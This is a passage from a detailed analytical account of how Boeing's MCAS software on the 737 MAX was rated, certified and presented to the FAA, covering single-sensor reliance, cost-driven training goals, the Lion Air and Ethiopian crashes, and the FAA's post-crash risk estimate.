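Boeing reviewed the ratings after it enlarged MCAS and kept them. It argued that an unwanted movement had always been worse at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. If that case was still "major", the less severe low-speed case could not raise the rating. The physics partly supports this, but the argument covers only one movement at a time. At low speed, two uncorrected movements were now enough to use up all the nose-down travel, compared with seven under the old limit. An aircraft pushed nose-down also gains speed, which increases the effect of the misplaced stabiliser.

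KNKT's account of the testing is inconsistent. It reports, from Boeing's documents, that pilots had tried the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it "minor", but in its analysis it says that no one had simulated a movement of that size. The NTSB reports that pilots did a re-evaluation in the simulator but doesn't specify the movement. These accounts therefore don't establish that Boeing never tested the 2.5-degree movement in the simulator. Boeing did decide that the three-second failure needed no new simulator session at low speed.

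The evidence on repeated MCAS activation is more consistent. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed it during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement before the next. They did not test this. Their judgement depended on the assumption that pilots would always trim completely, which a test should have examined.

Boeing also never simulated the failure that would set off MCAS in flight. Its engineers created an unwanted activation by sending a movement command straight to the stabiliser. The pilots in the simulator felt the nose drop and the column grow heavy, and saw the trim wheel beside them turn, while everything else in the cockpit was normal.

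A falsely high angle-of-attack reading affects more than MCAS, because each sensor also feeds the stall warning on its side and the calculations of airspeed and altitude. On the Lion Air aircraft, the bad sensor set off the stick shaker, a motor that noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also produced messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, and lit a warning about the control forces. The shaker ran continuously from lift-off, before MCAS activated. KNKT thinks its noise may have stopped the crew from hearing the trim wheel turn, which was one of the main cues Boeing expected pilots to use to recognise the failure.

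The memorised procedure was a doubtful safeguard too. Boeing expected pilots to treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to the trim motor. But a runaway normally continues until someone stops it, whereas MCAS stopped by itself, could be interrupted with the trim switches, and then paused for five seconds before it could start again. A crew could easily take those pauses as a sign that the trim was working.

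The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect a pilot's response, and that FAA guidance did not clearly direct manufacturers to test for this. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a given design, and that the qualitative methods were not "very satisfactory". After the crashes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected.

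The pilots in the simulator were not typical either. KNKT notes that test pilots normally have exceptional skill and know more about an aircraft's design than airline pilots do, although they train to imitate an average crew. Test pilots who know about a system would find it hard to react to its failure like a crew that had never heard of it.

### Why one sensor was allowed

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare them. Comparing two readings does not always reveal which is wrong, but the software could have switched itself off when they differed. MCAS was meant for rare manoeuvres, so switching it off after a sensor fault would have made little difference in ordinary flight.

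The "major" rating meant that Boeing did not have to do this, or either of two analyses required for "hazardous" and "catastrophic" failures. A failure modes and effects analysis identifies how each component could fail and traces the effects on the wider system. A fault tree starts with the feared event and works down to every failure or combination of failures that could cause it. A fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation would have shown that the failure of a single sensor could cause it. KNKT believes that the failure modes and effects analysis would have identified the weakness and that the fault tree would have shown whether the design met its numerical limit.

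Boeing did analyse bad air data for the cockpit displays of airspeed and altitude. It examined the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other. It found that this combination could be catastrophic until the crew recognised it, but was acceptable because two independent failures in sequence were so unlikely. That reasoning did not apply to MCAS, which did not use both sensors and could be triggered by a single false reading.

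In 2015, Boeing engineers and a unit member were worried that MCAS relied on one sensor. In 2016, they raised concerns about false sensor readings and whether a pilot could counter repeated activation. The House Committee found that colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and in some cases dismissed them. The FAA's (2022) summary of the aircraft's later redesign listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

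### The ratings worked through with numbers

KNKT offers a rough failure rate for the sensor. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, about 250 MAX aircraft were in service. KNKT assumed that each had flown 2,000 hours, for a total of 500,000. With two sensors on each aircraft, that makes a million hours of sensor use, in which one sensor had failed:

1 failure ÷ (250 × 2,000 × 2) = 1 / 1,000,000 per hour

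MCAS used one sensor at a time, so this is also roughly its chance of receiving a false reading in each flight hour. For simplicity, we assume that every sensor failure gives a falsely high reading and occurs when MCAS can act on it.

A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, and Boeing could not have calculated it before the crash. Boeing's older records provide a check. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the 737 fleet had 25 stick shaker activations, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. If all 25 were sensor failures, the rate per sensor, with two sensors on each aircraft, is about one in 19 million hours. The true rate could be higher, since KNKT describes the 25 as events during or shortly after take-off.

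| Rating of an unwanted activation | Permitted rate per flight hour | Sensor fails once in 1 million hours | Sensor fails once in 19 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Acceptable, by a factor of 10 | Acceptable, by a factor of about 190 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Too frequent, by a factor of 10 | Acceptable, by a factor of about 2 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | Too frequent, by a factor of 1,000 | Too frequent, by a factor of about 50 |

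Under the "major" rating, one sensor is reliable enough at either failure rate. KNKT argues that a "hazardous" rating would have ruled out a single sensor, and says that meeting that class's limit generally requires measurements from two. This is true at KNKT's own failure rate, but at the older fleet's rate a single sensor just passes. A "hazardous" rating would still have required the detailed analyses, which might have led Boeing to add the second sensor. Only a "catastrophic" rating rules out a single sensor whichever rate is right. It would rule out even a much more reliable one, because the FAA's fail-safe principle does not allow one failure to cause a catastrophe.

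A comparison of two sensors changes the arithmetic. If each fails once in a million hours, the failures are independent, and a flight lasts an hour (all assumed figures), the chance that both fail on the same flight is

(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 1,000,000) = 1 / 1,000,000,000,000

That is a thousand times better than the limit for "catastrophic". The true figure would be worse, because a single cause, such as the same calibration mistake, could affect both sensors, but two sensors still leave a wide margin.

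The single-sensor design also relied heavily on pilots. Suppose a false reading leads to a crash only when the crew fails to respond properly. If there were one false reading in a million hours, keeping crashes from this cause below one in a billion hours would mean that crews could fail at most once in 1,000 such events. At the lower sensor rate, they could fail about once in 50. Boeing did not make this calculation because its assessment assumed that crews would respond correctly and in time. Simulator sessions flown by test pilots, without the alarms, could not have shown that airline crews would respond properly 999 times in 1,000.

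## 2011 to 2017: how schedule and cost pressure shaped what the FAA was told

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on pilots to handle a failure, but Boeing was promising airlines that pilots moving from the 737 NG to the MAX would not need simulator training. That promise helped sell the aircraft, and it gave Boeing employees a reason to play down MCAS to the FAA and keep it out of the pilots' manual.

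### The race with Airbus

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising airlines up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new small airliner instead. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called Boeing's chief executive. He said American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, and Boeing would have to offer something similar soon to keep the airline's business. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes this account of the call from the *New York Times*.

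In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. Boeing launched the MAX the following month with commitments for 496 aircraft from five customers. Putting new engines on the 737 would be quicker and cheaper than developing a new aircraft. One industry analyst estimated the development cost at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. Boeing was also reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on every 787 it built.

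*Delegated to Boeing*, a press report copied to a pilots' forum, said that development of the MAX ran nine months behind that of Airbus's A320neo. Several FAA technical experts told its reporters that their managers had urged them to speed up the certification. These are recollections from after the crashes, but they suggest that Boeing's schedule also affected the people checking its work.

Senior managers on Boeing's MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the day Boeing would first power up a MAX in the factory, and later to the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme from 2013, told investigators that the clock was both an "excitement generator" and a reminder of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

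Clocks and bonuses are common on large projects, and neither proves that anyone skipped a safety check. Boeing's cuts to testing are more direct evidence of how cost pressure affected that work. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics to lower costs. Regression testing checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. These hours covered far more than MCAS, and the cuts do not show that Boeing would otherwise have found the flaws in MCAS.

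### Approval as a changed 737

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012. In June it gave the FAA a paper listing 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous model, including 13 changes to the flight controls. The paper mentioned MCAS briefly among the software changes.

The FAA decided in July that the new version was a significant change to the aircraft as a whole, so the MAX had to meet current rules wherever the changes affected it, unless Boeing could justify an exception. A manufacturer can ask for an exception if complying would add little to safety or would be impractical, and it can cite cost as part of that argument.

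Boeing used this option for the cockpit alerts. Since 1982 most newly designed airliners have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritise them. The 737 did not have one, and Boeing employees recognised in June 2012 that its older alerts would not meet the current rule. In an internal presentation, they warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and wanted the agreement of Boeing's unit members and the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception.

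The rule allows arguments about cost, so making one was not improper in itself. But the exception left MAX pilots with an older alerting system, and some experts believe the newer one might have reduced the confusion on the accident flights.

The transportation secretary's Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of an amended one, and the experts consistently said no. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, disagreed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, he described a "slice and dice" approach to certification in which MCAS escaped proper scrutiny. A later audit, summarised by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, gives his view some support. It found that FAA guidance did not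 adequately deal with new technology added to existing models.

Both sides may be partly right. A new certificate would have prevented Boeing from keeping the old alerts on the grounds that the 737 already had them, but it would not have corrected the company's standard assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

### What simulator training would have cost

The FAA grades the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft on a scale from level A, which requires only reading, to level E. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Teal told investigators this was a "design objective" of the programme.

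Boeing had put a price on missing that objective. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, that would reduce the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order and an option to buy 191 more, so the minimum cost to Boeing would have been

200 × $1 million = $200 million on the firm orders alone, or

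391 × $1 million = $391 million if Southwest took up every option.

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX it delivered. By that estimate, the discount would have taken about 7 to 8 percent of the profit on each of Southwest's aircraft, which was substantial but not enough to ruin the programme. Boeing may have worried more about other customers, because it was marketing the MAX to airlines around the world as not requiring simulator training. In February 2015 its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned Leverkuhn, Teal and others that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were not enough simulators.

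In July 2014, Boeing stated in a press release that pilots qualified on the 737 NG would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. The FAA provisionally approved level B training in August 2016. It estimated that pilots could complete the training in about two hours, although Boeing had allowed for up to 16 hours.

The training target also affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a feature the 787 already had, synthetic airspeed, which is a computer-calculated speed that can be compared with the measured one. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Synthetic airspeed may not have helped the crews in the 2018 and 2019 crashes, but the documents directly connect the training target to the decision to reject this safety feature.

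Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 from 2015 to 2018, defended the target forcefully. In March 2017, the month the FAA approved the MAX, he wrote to colleagues that "Boeing will not allow" a simulator training requirement "to happen" and would confront any regulator who tried to impose one. Some foreign airlines asked for simulator training, and Forkner talked at least one of them out of it. That December he wrote to a colleague, "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." A jury later acquitted him of fraud. His messages are boastful, but they agree with Boeing's official position. In September 2016 the company had given its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the level B training.

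### The June 2013 meeting

By May 2013 Boeing employees had identified MCAS as a risk to the level B target. On 7 June one of them circulated the minutes of a meeting about how to describe it. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if the employees emphasised that MCAS was a new function. They decided to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a unit member agreed.

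Boeing's engineers had developed MCAS as an extension of speed trim, so the description was not false. Boeing did not hide the software altogether either, since it had named MCAS in its 2012 paper. According to the Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing officials also mentioned MCAS in meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013, but emphasised the larger engines and other differences from the previous model. The evidence against Boeing is in the minutes, which record that its employees chose the description partly because they expected it to lead to less scrutiny, and a person who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed.

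The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reported the Inspector General's finding that FAA officials approved MCAS without clearly understanding how it worked and concentrated on areas they considered high-risk, such as the engines and changes to the landing gear. This focus was reasonable given what they had been told, but the FAA could have asked more questions, and the House Committee criticised it for not doing so.

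In June 2013 MCAS was still the mild first version, so the employees at the meeting were playing down a system that seemed fairly harmless. Their decision became much more dangerous in 2016, when Boeing expanded MCAS and key FAA engineers still thought it was the earlier version.

### The omission from the pilots' manual

On 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved the revision that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Forkner emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove references to MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, which tells pilots how the aircraft's systems work and what procedures to follow. The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn of the MCAS revision until after the Lion Air crash.

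The House Committee found it unclear whether anyone had coordinated the two actions, though the timing looks suspicious. Boeing may have removed MCAS from the manual because the system had just become more powerful and harder to explain. Or Forkner may have been following the existing plan to keep training to a minimum, and the dates coincided by chance. Either way, the FAA made its decision without a fact it needed.

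In January 2019, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its rationale for leaving MCAS out of the manual was still valid and that adding MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". The omission made some sense, because the manual was already long and pilots would rarely have noticed MCAS if it worked properly. But Boeing was counting on pilots to recognise and stop a malfunction, and the omission made that harder.

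### Who knew about the 2016 revision

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) published a timeline of the certification. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), a news account of that timeline, reported that Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing its revision of MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not.

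| Group | What they knew before approval | What they did not know or did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's programme head and chief project engineer | That MCAS would have more power at low speed, because they approved it | Teal did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| Boeing unit members | At least one had concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | They did not take those concerns to the FAA |
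| FAA flight-test staff | That Boeing had changed MCAS | Key colleagues in other FAA offices did not learn of the change |
| FAA certification engineers | The earlier description of MCAS | Key engineers did not know of the revision |
| FAA training specialists | That Boeing wanted MCAS out of the manual | They did not know of the revision |

The FAA received Boeing's safety assessments in November 2016 and January 2017, and approved the aircraft about two months after the second. According to the Department of Transportation OIG, the agency did not fully understand the assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's training specialists had provisionally approved level B pilot training in August 2016, five months after Boeing revised MCAS, without knowing about the revision.

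Knowledge was scattered within both the FAA and Boeing, so these facts do not support an account in which Boeing knew everything and the FAA knew nothing. Some FAA staff knew of the change, but the agency's offices failed to share what they had. At Boeing, Teal told investigators that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. When he approved the revision, he had not heard about the "catastrophic" simulator result of 2012.

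Still, Boeing was much better placed than the FAA to put the facts together, because it had designed MCAS and held the test results. The FAA first assembled a complete picture of the system in a review it began in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

### How the delegated share grew

According to the Insurance Journal, the FAA at first kept the assessment of MCAS, then delegated final approval to Boeing. If it had kept the assessment, the FAA could have found the gaps itself.

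At first the FAA kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for the MAX and delegated the other 38 percent to Boeing. By 2016 it had delegated 87 percent of the certification work, including the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. If both figures count plans and the total was still 93, the FAA would have kept about 12.

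Such increases were normal, so this one alone does not show that the FAA gave in to pressure. The more serious failure was to delegate the approval of MCAS without a reliable way to take that work back if the system became more dangerous. A large change to a system that can move the tail by itself should have prompted the FAA to reconsider, but key engineers who might have done so did not know about the change. Fierce Electronics also reported that the auditors found the FAA had no robust way to focus its oversight of delegated work on the greatest risks.

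### What four sets of unit members did not pass on

The House Committee identified four cases on the MAX programme in which it judged that unit members had failed to represent the FAA's interests.

**The description of MCAS, 2013.** A unit member agreed to play down MCAS as a new function. The Committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the plan or the reason for it.

At least four unit members knew about the test pilot's slow reaction in the simulator in 2012 and its "catastrophic" result, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing engineers were still recording the result between 2015 and 2018, in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS. Boeing told the Committee that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and that it had not been required to share them.

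On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft. A unit member later raised concerns, including about what would happen if the angle-of-attack sensor was wrong. Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the unit member did not take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". His reply described fairly accurately what later happened on the Lion Air flight.

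**The faulty sensor alert, 2017 and 2018.** The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80 percent of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, after the FAA had approved the MAX. A unit member agreed to delay the correction until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

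The Committee accepted that not all four cases broke FAA rules or guidance. The faulty alert is probably the clearest breach. The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said in 2019 that the safety regulations had not required the alert, but once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. But apparently no rule required Boeing to report the simulator result.

The 2016 case is perhaps the most revealing because the unit member noticed the danger and raised it with Boeing colleagues. Those colleagues had an interest in the schedule, and the concern went no further. More independence might have made the unit member readier to tell the FAA, but a clear duty to disclose, which Boeing's procedures lacked, would have left them much less choice. The House Committee argued that Boeing's silence about the simulator result showed the need for a disclosure requirement.

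### The 2016 survey of unit members

In November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification, Boeing reported the results of an internal survey of its unit members. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee.

The second figure is arguably more worrying, because if nearly three in ten respondents were afraid to report interference, the FAA could not assume that a lack of complaints meant there was no problem. Boeing evidently knew about this fear, since it had run the survey and compiled the results.

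The survey is weaker evidence about MCAS. Its percentages describe only the people who answered, and unit members who felt pressured may have been more eager to respond, or more afraid to. "Perceived" pressure could mean anything from frequent questions about deadlines to a threat. Boeing's unit members also worked on several aircraft, not just the MAX. The Inspector General reported concerns about undue pressure at multiple Boeing sites, which led the FAA to issue a formal compliance action in November 2018, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). But the Insurance Journal noted that those findings did not directly concern work on the MAX.

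Some FAA employees were also afraid to report problems. In a 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 34 percent of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues. Moving the work from Boeing to the FAA would have removed the conflict of interest, but the FAA engineers who took it over might also have hesitated to raise a problem.

### Did pressure lead to the "major" rating?

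The documents show that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, that its employees described MCAS with that goal in mind, and that managers rejected at least one safety feature partly for the same reason. The House Committee's findings include no similar document about the hazard rating, such as an email in which someone proposes calling an MCAS failure "major" to save money or time.

There is a plausible explanation for Boeing's rating of MCAS that does not involve pressure. Boeing first rated the system in late 2012, about seven months before the meeting on how to describe it, and the first version was fairly weak. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were its usual ones and agreed with FAA guidance. Engineers with no deadline might have reached the same rating. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans on the House Committee took a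 similar view of the whole certification, saying that the FAA had followed its process and that decisions had rested on assumptions the FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

The argument that pressure had an effect is based on incentives. A higher rating would have required more analysis and might have led Boeing to add a second sensor. Treating slow pilot reactions as a serious danger would have strengthened the case for simulator training. The Southwest contract was already a year old when Boeing made the first rating, so its managers knew what that training could cost. Even without falsifying anything, engineers who know that a bad result will be expensive may accept a convenient assumption or decide that another test is unnecessary.

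This inference is stronger for 2016 than for 2012. Boeing revised MCAS after the first flight and about a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, when a new sensor arrangement or a change to the training could have caused serious delay. It then kept the old rating without testing repeated activation. Boeing had a technical argument for keeping the rating, so the decision does not prove that the schedule was the reason, but schedule pressure makes such decisions more likely.

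Some often-cited evidence of pressure at Boeing has little to do with the rating. The Senate Commerce Committee described "relentless" schedule pressure on the staff who built the MAX, and a factory supervisor warned managers in June 2018 that the pressure was affecting quality. These are serious complaints about production, but a MAX built without defects would still have had the same version of MCAS.

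Boeing did not always put the schedule first. In March 2016, a badly designed switch let a test pilot accidentally shut down an engine. Boeing corrected the design, although a former employee said some senior officials were reluctant. In May 2017, days before the first delivery, it suspended MAX flights because a supplier might have provided defective engine parts. Both cases concerned physical faults. Assessing the danger from MCAS meant predicting how pilots would behave, and that prediction was easier to dispute and much easier to put off testing.

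## 2018 to 2020: two crashes and a second examination of the design

Investigators know of three airline crews that faced an unwanted MCAS activation, and two of them crashed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser movement, fully correct it with trim and, if needed, follow a memorised procedure. None of the three crews responded quite like that, including the one that landed safely.

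### The faulty sensor and the flight that survived

On 26 October 2018, warning flags for speed and altitude began appearing on the captain's display of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Two days later an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. This stopped the flags, but the replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

KNKT traced the error to Xtra Aerospace, a US company that had repaired the replacement sensor in 2017. If a switch on the company's test device was left in the wrong position, it could put an error into the calibration and hide it from the final check. Xtra had no written instructions for the device, and the local FAA office that accepted the equipment did not notice. A test after installation should have caught the mistake, but the engineer in Denpasar did not record the readings, so KNKT could not establish whether he had done the test properly.

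The aircraft flew to Jakarta that night with 182 passengers. The stick shaker started at lift-off and ran for 96 minutes. The captain compared the two pilots' displays, judged his own to be wrong, and gave control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against a standby instrument, which confirmed his judgement. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer trimmed against MCAS's stabiliser movements, but after the third he said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided the stabiliser was running away and cut the power to its motor. When he later restored the power, the stabiliser began moving again almost at once, so he cut the power for the rest of the flight.

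This crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find the solution. They had that long only because the first officer kept trimming back most of each movement. They also had a third pilot to help, and a captain who knew that the sensor had just been replaced. The flight shows that pilots could survive the failure without knowing about MCAS, but it is poor evidence that an ordinary crew would find the solution within seconds.

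The captain then left the next crew and the engineers with an incomplete account. He logged the disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or that he had cut the trim power. His separate safety report did mention the trim "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. KNKT considered the flight a serious incident that should have led to an investigation, and called the decision to continue to Jakarta highly unusual. Of the 30 flights with a stick shaker activation in Boeing's records since 2001, only five had continued to their destination.

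### Lion Air flight 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October with a new crew, and the stick shaker started again. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond and began reading the right checklist almost four minutes later.

MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. They extended the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS, but later retracted them. The flight recorder shows 21 activations over about the next five minutes. The captain countered each one with the trim switches and roughly held his altitude. He never cut power to the motor, apparently because he did not recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser.

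He then handed control to the first officer without describing the trimming he had been doing. The stabiliser setting was 5.4 units at that point, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS moved the nose down for | First officer trimmed back for | Setting | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | Not given |
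| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in total | 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 before he trimmed | 93 pounds |

For five minutes the captain more or less trimmed out each movement, as Boeing expected pilots to do. He then passed the controls to a colleague who did not know this was needed, and within a minute the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

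KNKT listed nine contributing factors and did not rank them. Several concern the design of MCAS, the assumptions about pilots and the missing information in the manuals. Others concern the repair and installation of the sensor and the incomplete log. The last concerns the crew, who communicated poorly and struggled with checklists and manual flying, as they had in training. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload by giving them eight changes of heading after the crew reported a flight control problem, though the crew never declared an emergency.

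These factors weaken any claim that MCAS alone caused the crash, but they do not justify Boeing's hazard rating, because a safety assessment has to allow for average crews and ordinary maintenance mistakes.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had a warning that the Lion Air crews had lacked. On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin saying that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and that pilots should respond with the runaway stabiliser procedure. The FAA made its instructions mandatory the next day with an emergency directive. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had removed the name from its draft. Boeing first used the name in a message to airlines a few days later. Ethiopian Airlines said all its MAX pilots had been trained on the new instructions.

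Shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees while the right one reached 15.3, and the stick shaker started. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, the flight computer issued four nose-down commands after the autopilot disengaged, and three moved the stabiliser. The crew trimmed against the movement and cut power to the motor, as the bulletin instructed. They then tried to trim by hand, but it did not work.

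Cutting power to the motor stops further movement but does not reverse the movement MCAS has already made. The crew had left the engines near take-off power, and at high speed the force of the air on a badly trimmed tail can make the hand wheel very hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the crew restored power to the motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

This crash is therefore strong evidence against relying on the procedure alone, though the crew's control of speed also mattered. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to repeated MCAS commands caused by the false reading. Key.Aero reported that US and French investigators questioned the report's findings, and that the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, in which it asked for more attention to how the crew had handled the aircraft.

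### The alert that did not appear

A working alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed to the faulty part on the first Lion Air flight. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but did not tell the FAA until November 2018, after the Lion Air crash.

The alert's absence probably mattered most on the ground, because the alert would not have stopped MCAS or told pilots how to respond. The captain who landed in Jakarta never saw the alert, so he could not report it. KNKT found that this made it harder for engineers to identify the faulty sensor before the aircraft flew again.

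### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the first crash, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. They assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted activation. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over about 30 years in a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the emergency directive in force. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the analysis and published its results a year later.

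The number of deaths follows from the number of crashes. The FAA added five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board, so its estimate implies aircraft carrying about 184 people:

2,900 ÷ 15 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 184

It is also possible to work backwards to how often the FAA expected MCAS to misfire. Suppose that a crash happens whenever a crew fails to respond, and that every aircraft flies for the full 30 years:

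15 crashes × 100 = 1,500 unwanted activations

4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years

144,000 ÷ 1,500 = one activation every 96 aircraft-years

At an assumed 3,000 flight hours a year, that is one activation in about 290,000 hours. This is more than three times KNKT's rough failure rate for the sensor, so the FAA seems to have been fairly cautious about the sensor. Even if 99 crews in 100 coped, the crash rate would be about one in 29 million flight hours, some 35 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. MCAS therefore fell far short of the standard on the FAA's own inputs.

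The House Committee described the result as one fatal crash every two years. That is right as an average over the life of the fleet, but the fleet was still small in 2018, and the FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. The 387 aircraft delivered by March 2019 would accumulate about 226 aircraft-years during a seven-month wait for the fix, which implies two or three unwanted activations. Whether those led to a crash depended almost entirely on the pilots.

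| Share of crews that fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

The FAA assumed that 99 in 100 crews would handle the failure correctly, which left only about a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix. This makes the decision to keep flying easier to understand than the figure of 15 crashes does. But little evidence supported the assumption. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure by then, one had crashed. The emergency directive should have improved the odds, but nobody had shown that it would raise them to 99 in 100. The House Committee also pointed to the Boeing test pilot who had responded too slowly in a simulator in 2012, a result that Boeing had not shared with the FAA.

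### Why the fleet kept flying

The FAA treated the directive as a temporary measure and the software change as the permanent fix. Boeing expected to finish the change quickly, and on 27 November 2018 one of its officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that it might take "six weeks-ish".

The FAA's leaders also still regarded pilots as a reliable safeguard. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, later told investigators that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit design assumed that pilots would intervene. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Bahrami said he did not know the details of the risk estimate. The House Committee established that a review board in the FAA's Seattle office had seen the estimate, but could not determine which senior leaders had.

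Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, gave another explanation at a hearing that December, saying that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. But he later said in written answers that the FAA had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and that by the time it issued the directive, it had decided to require a design change.

Two reviews between the crashes could have prompted a tougher response. On 17 December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it, and that its hazard assessment still described the weaker, early version of MCAS. Boeing concluded that it had not broken any rules. In February 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing drafted its own review, which also found no breach. The draft listed some of the assumptions about MCAS as things that could be improved but did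 not have to be corrected.

Meanwhile Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. It proposed that pilots learn about the revised MCAS only by reading, the lowest level of training. The FAA doubted this would be enough but agreed to evaluate it in simulators on 13 March 2019.

### The grounding

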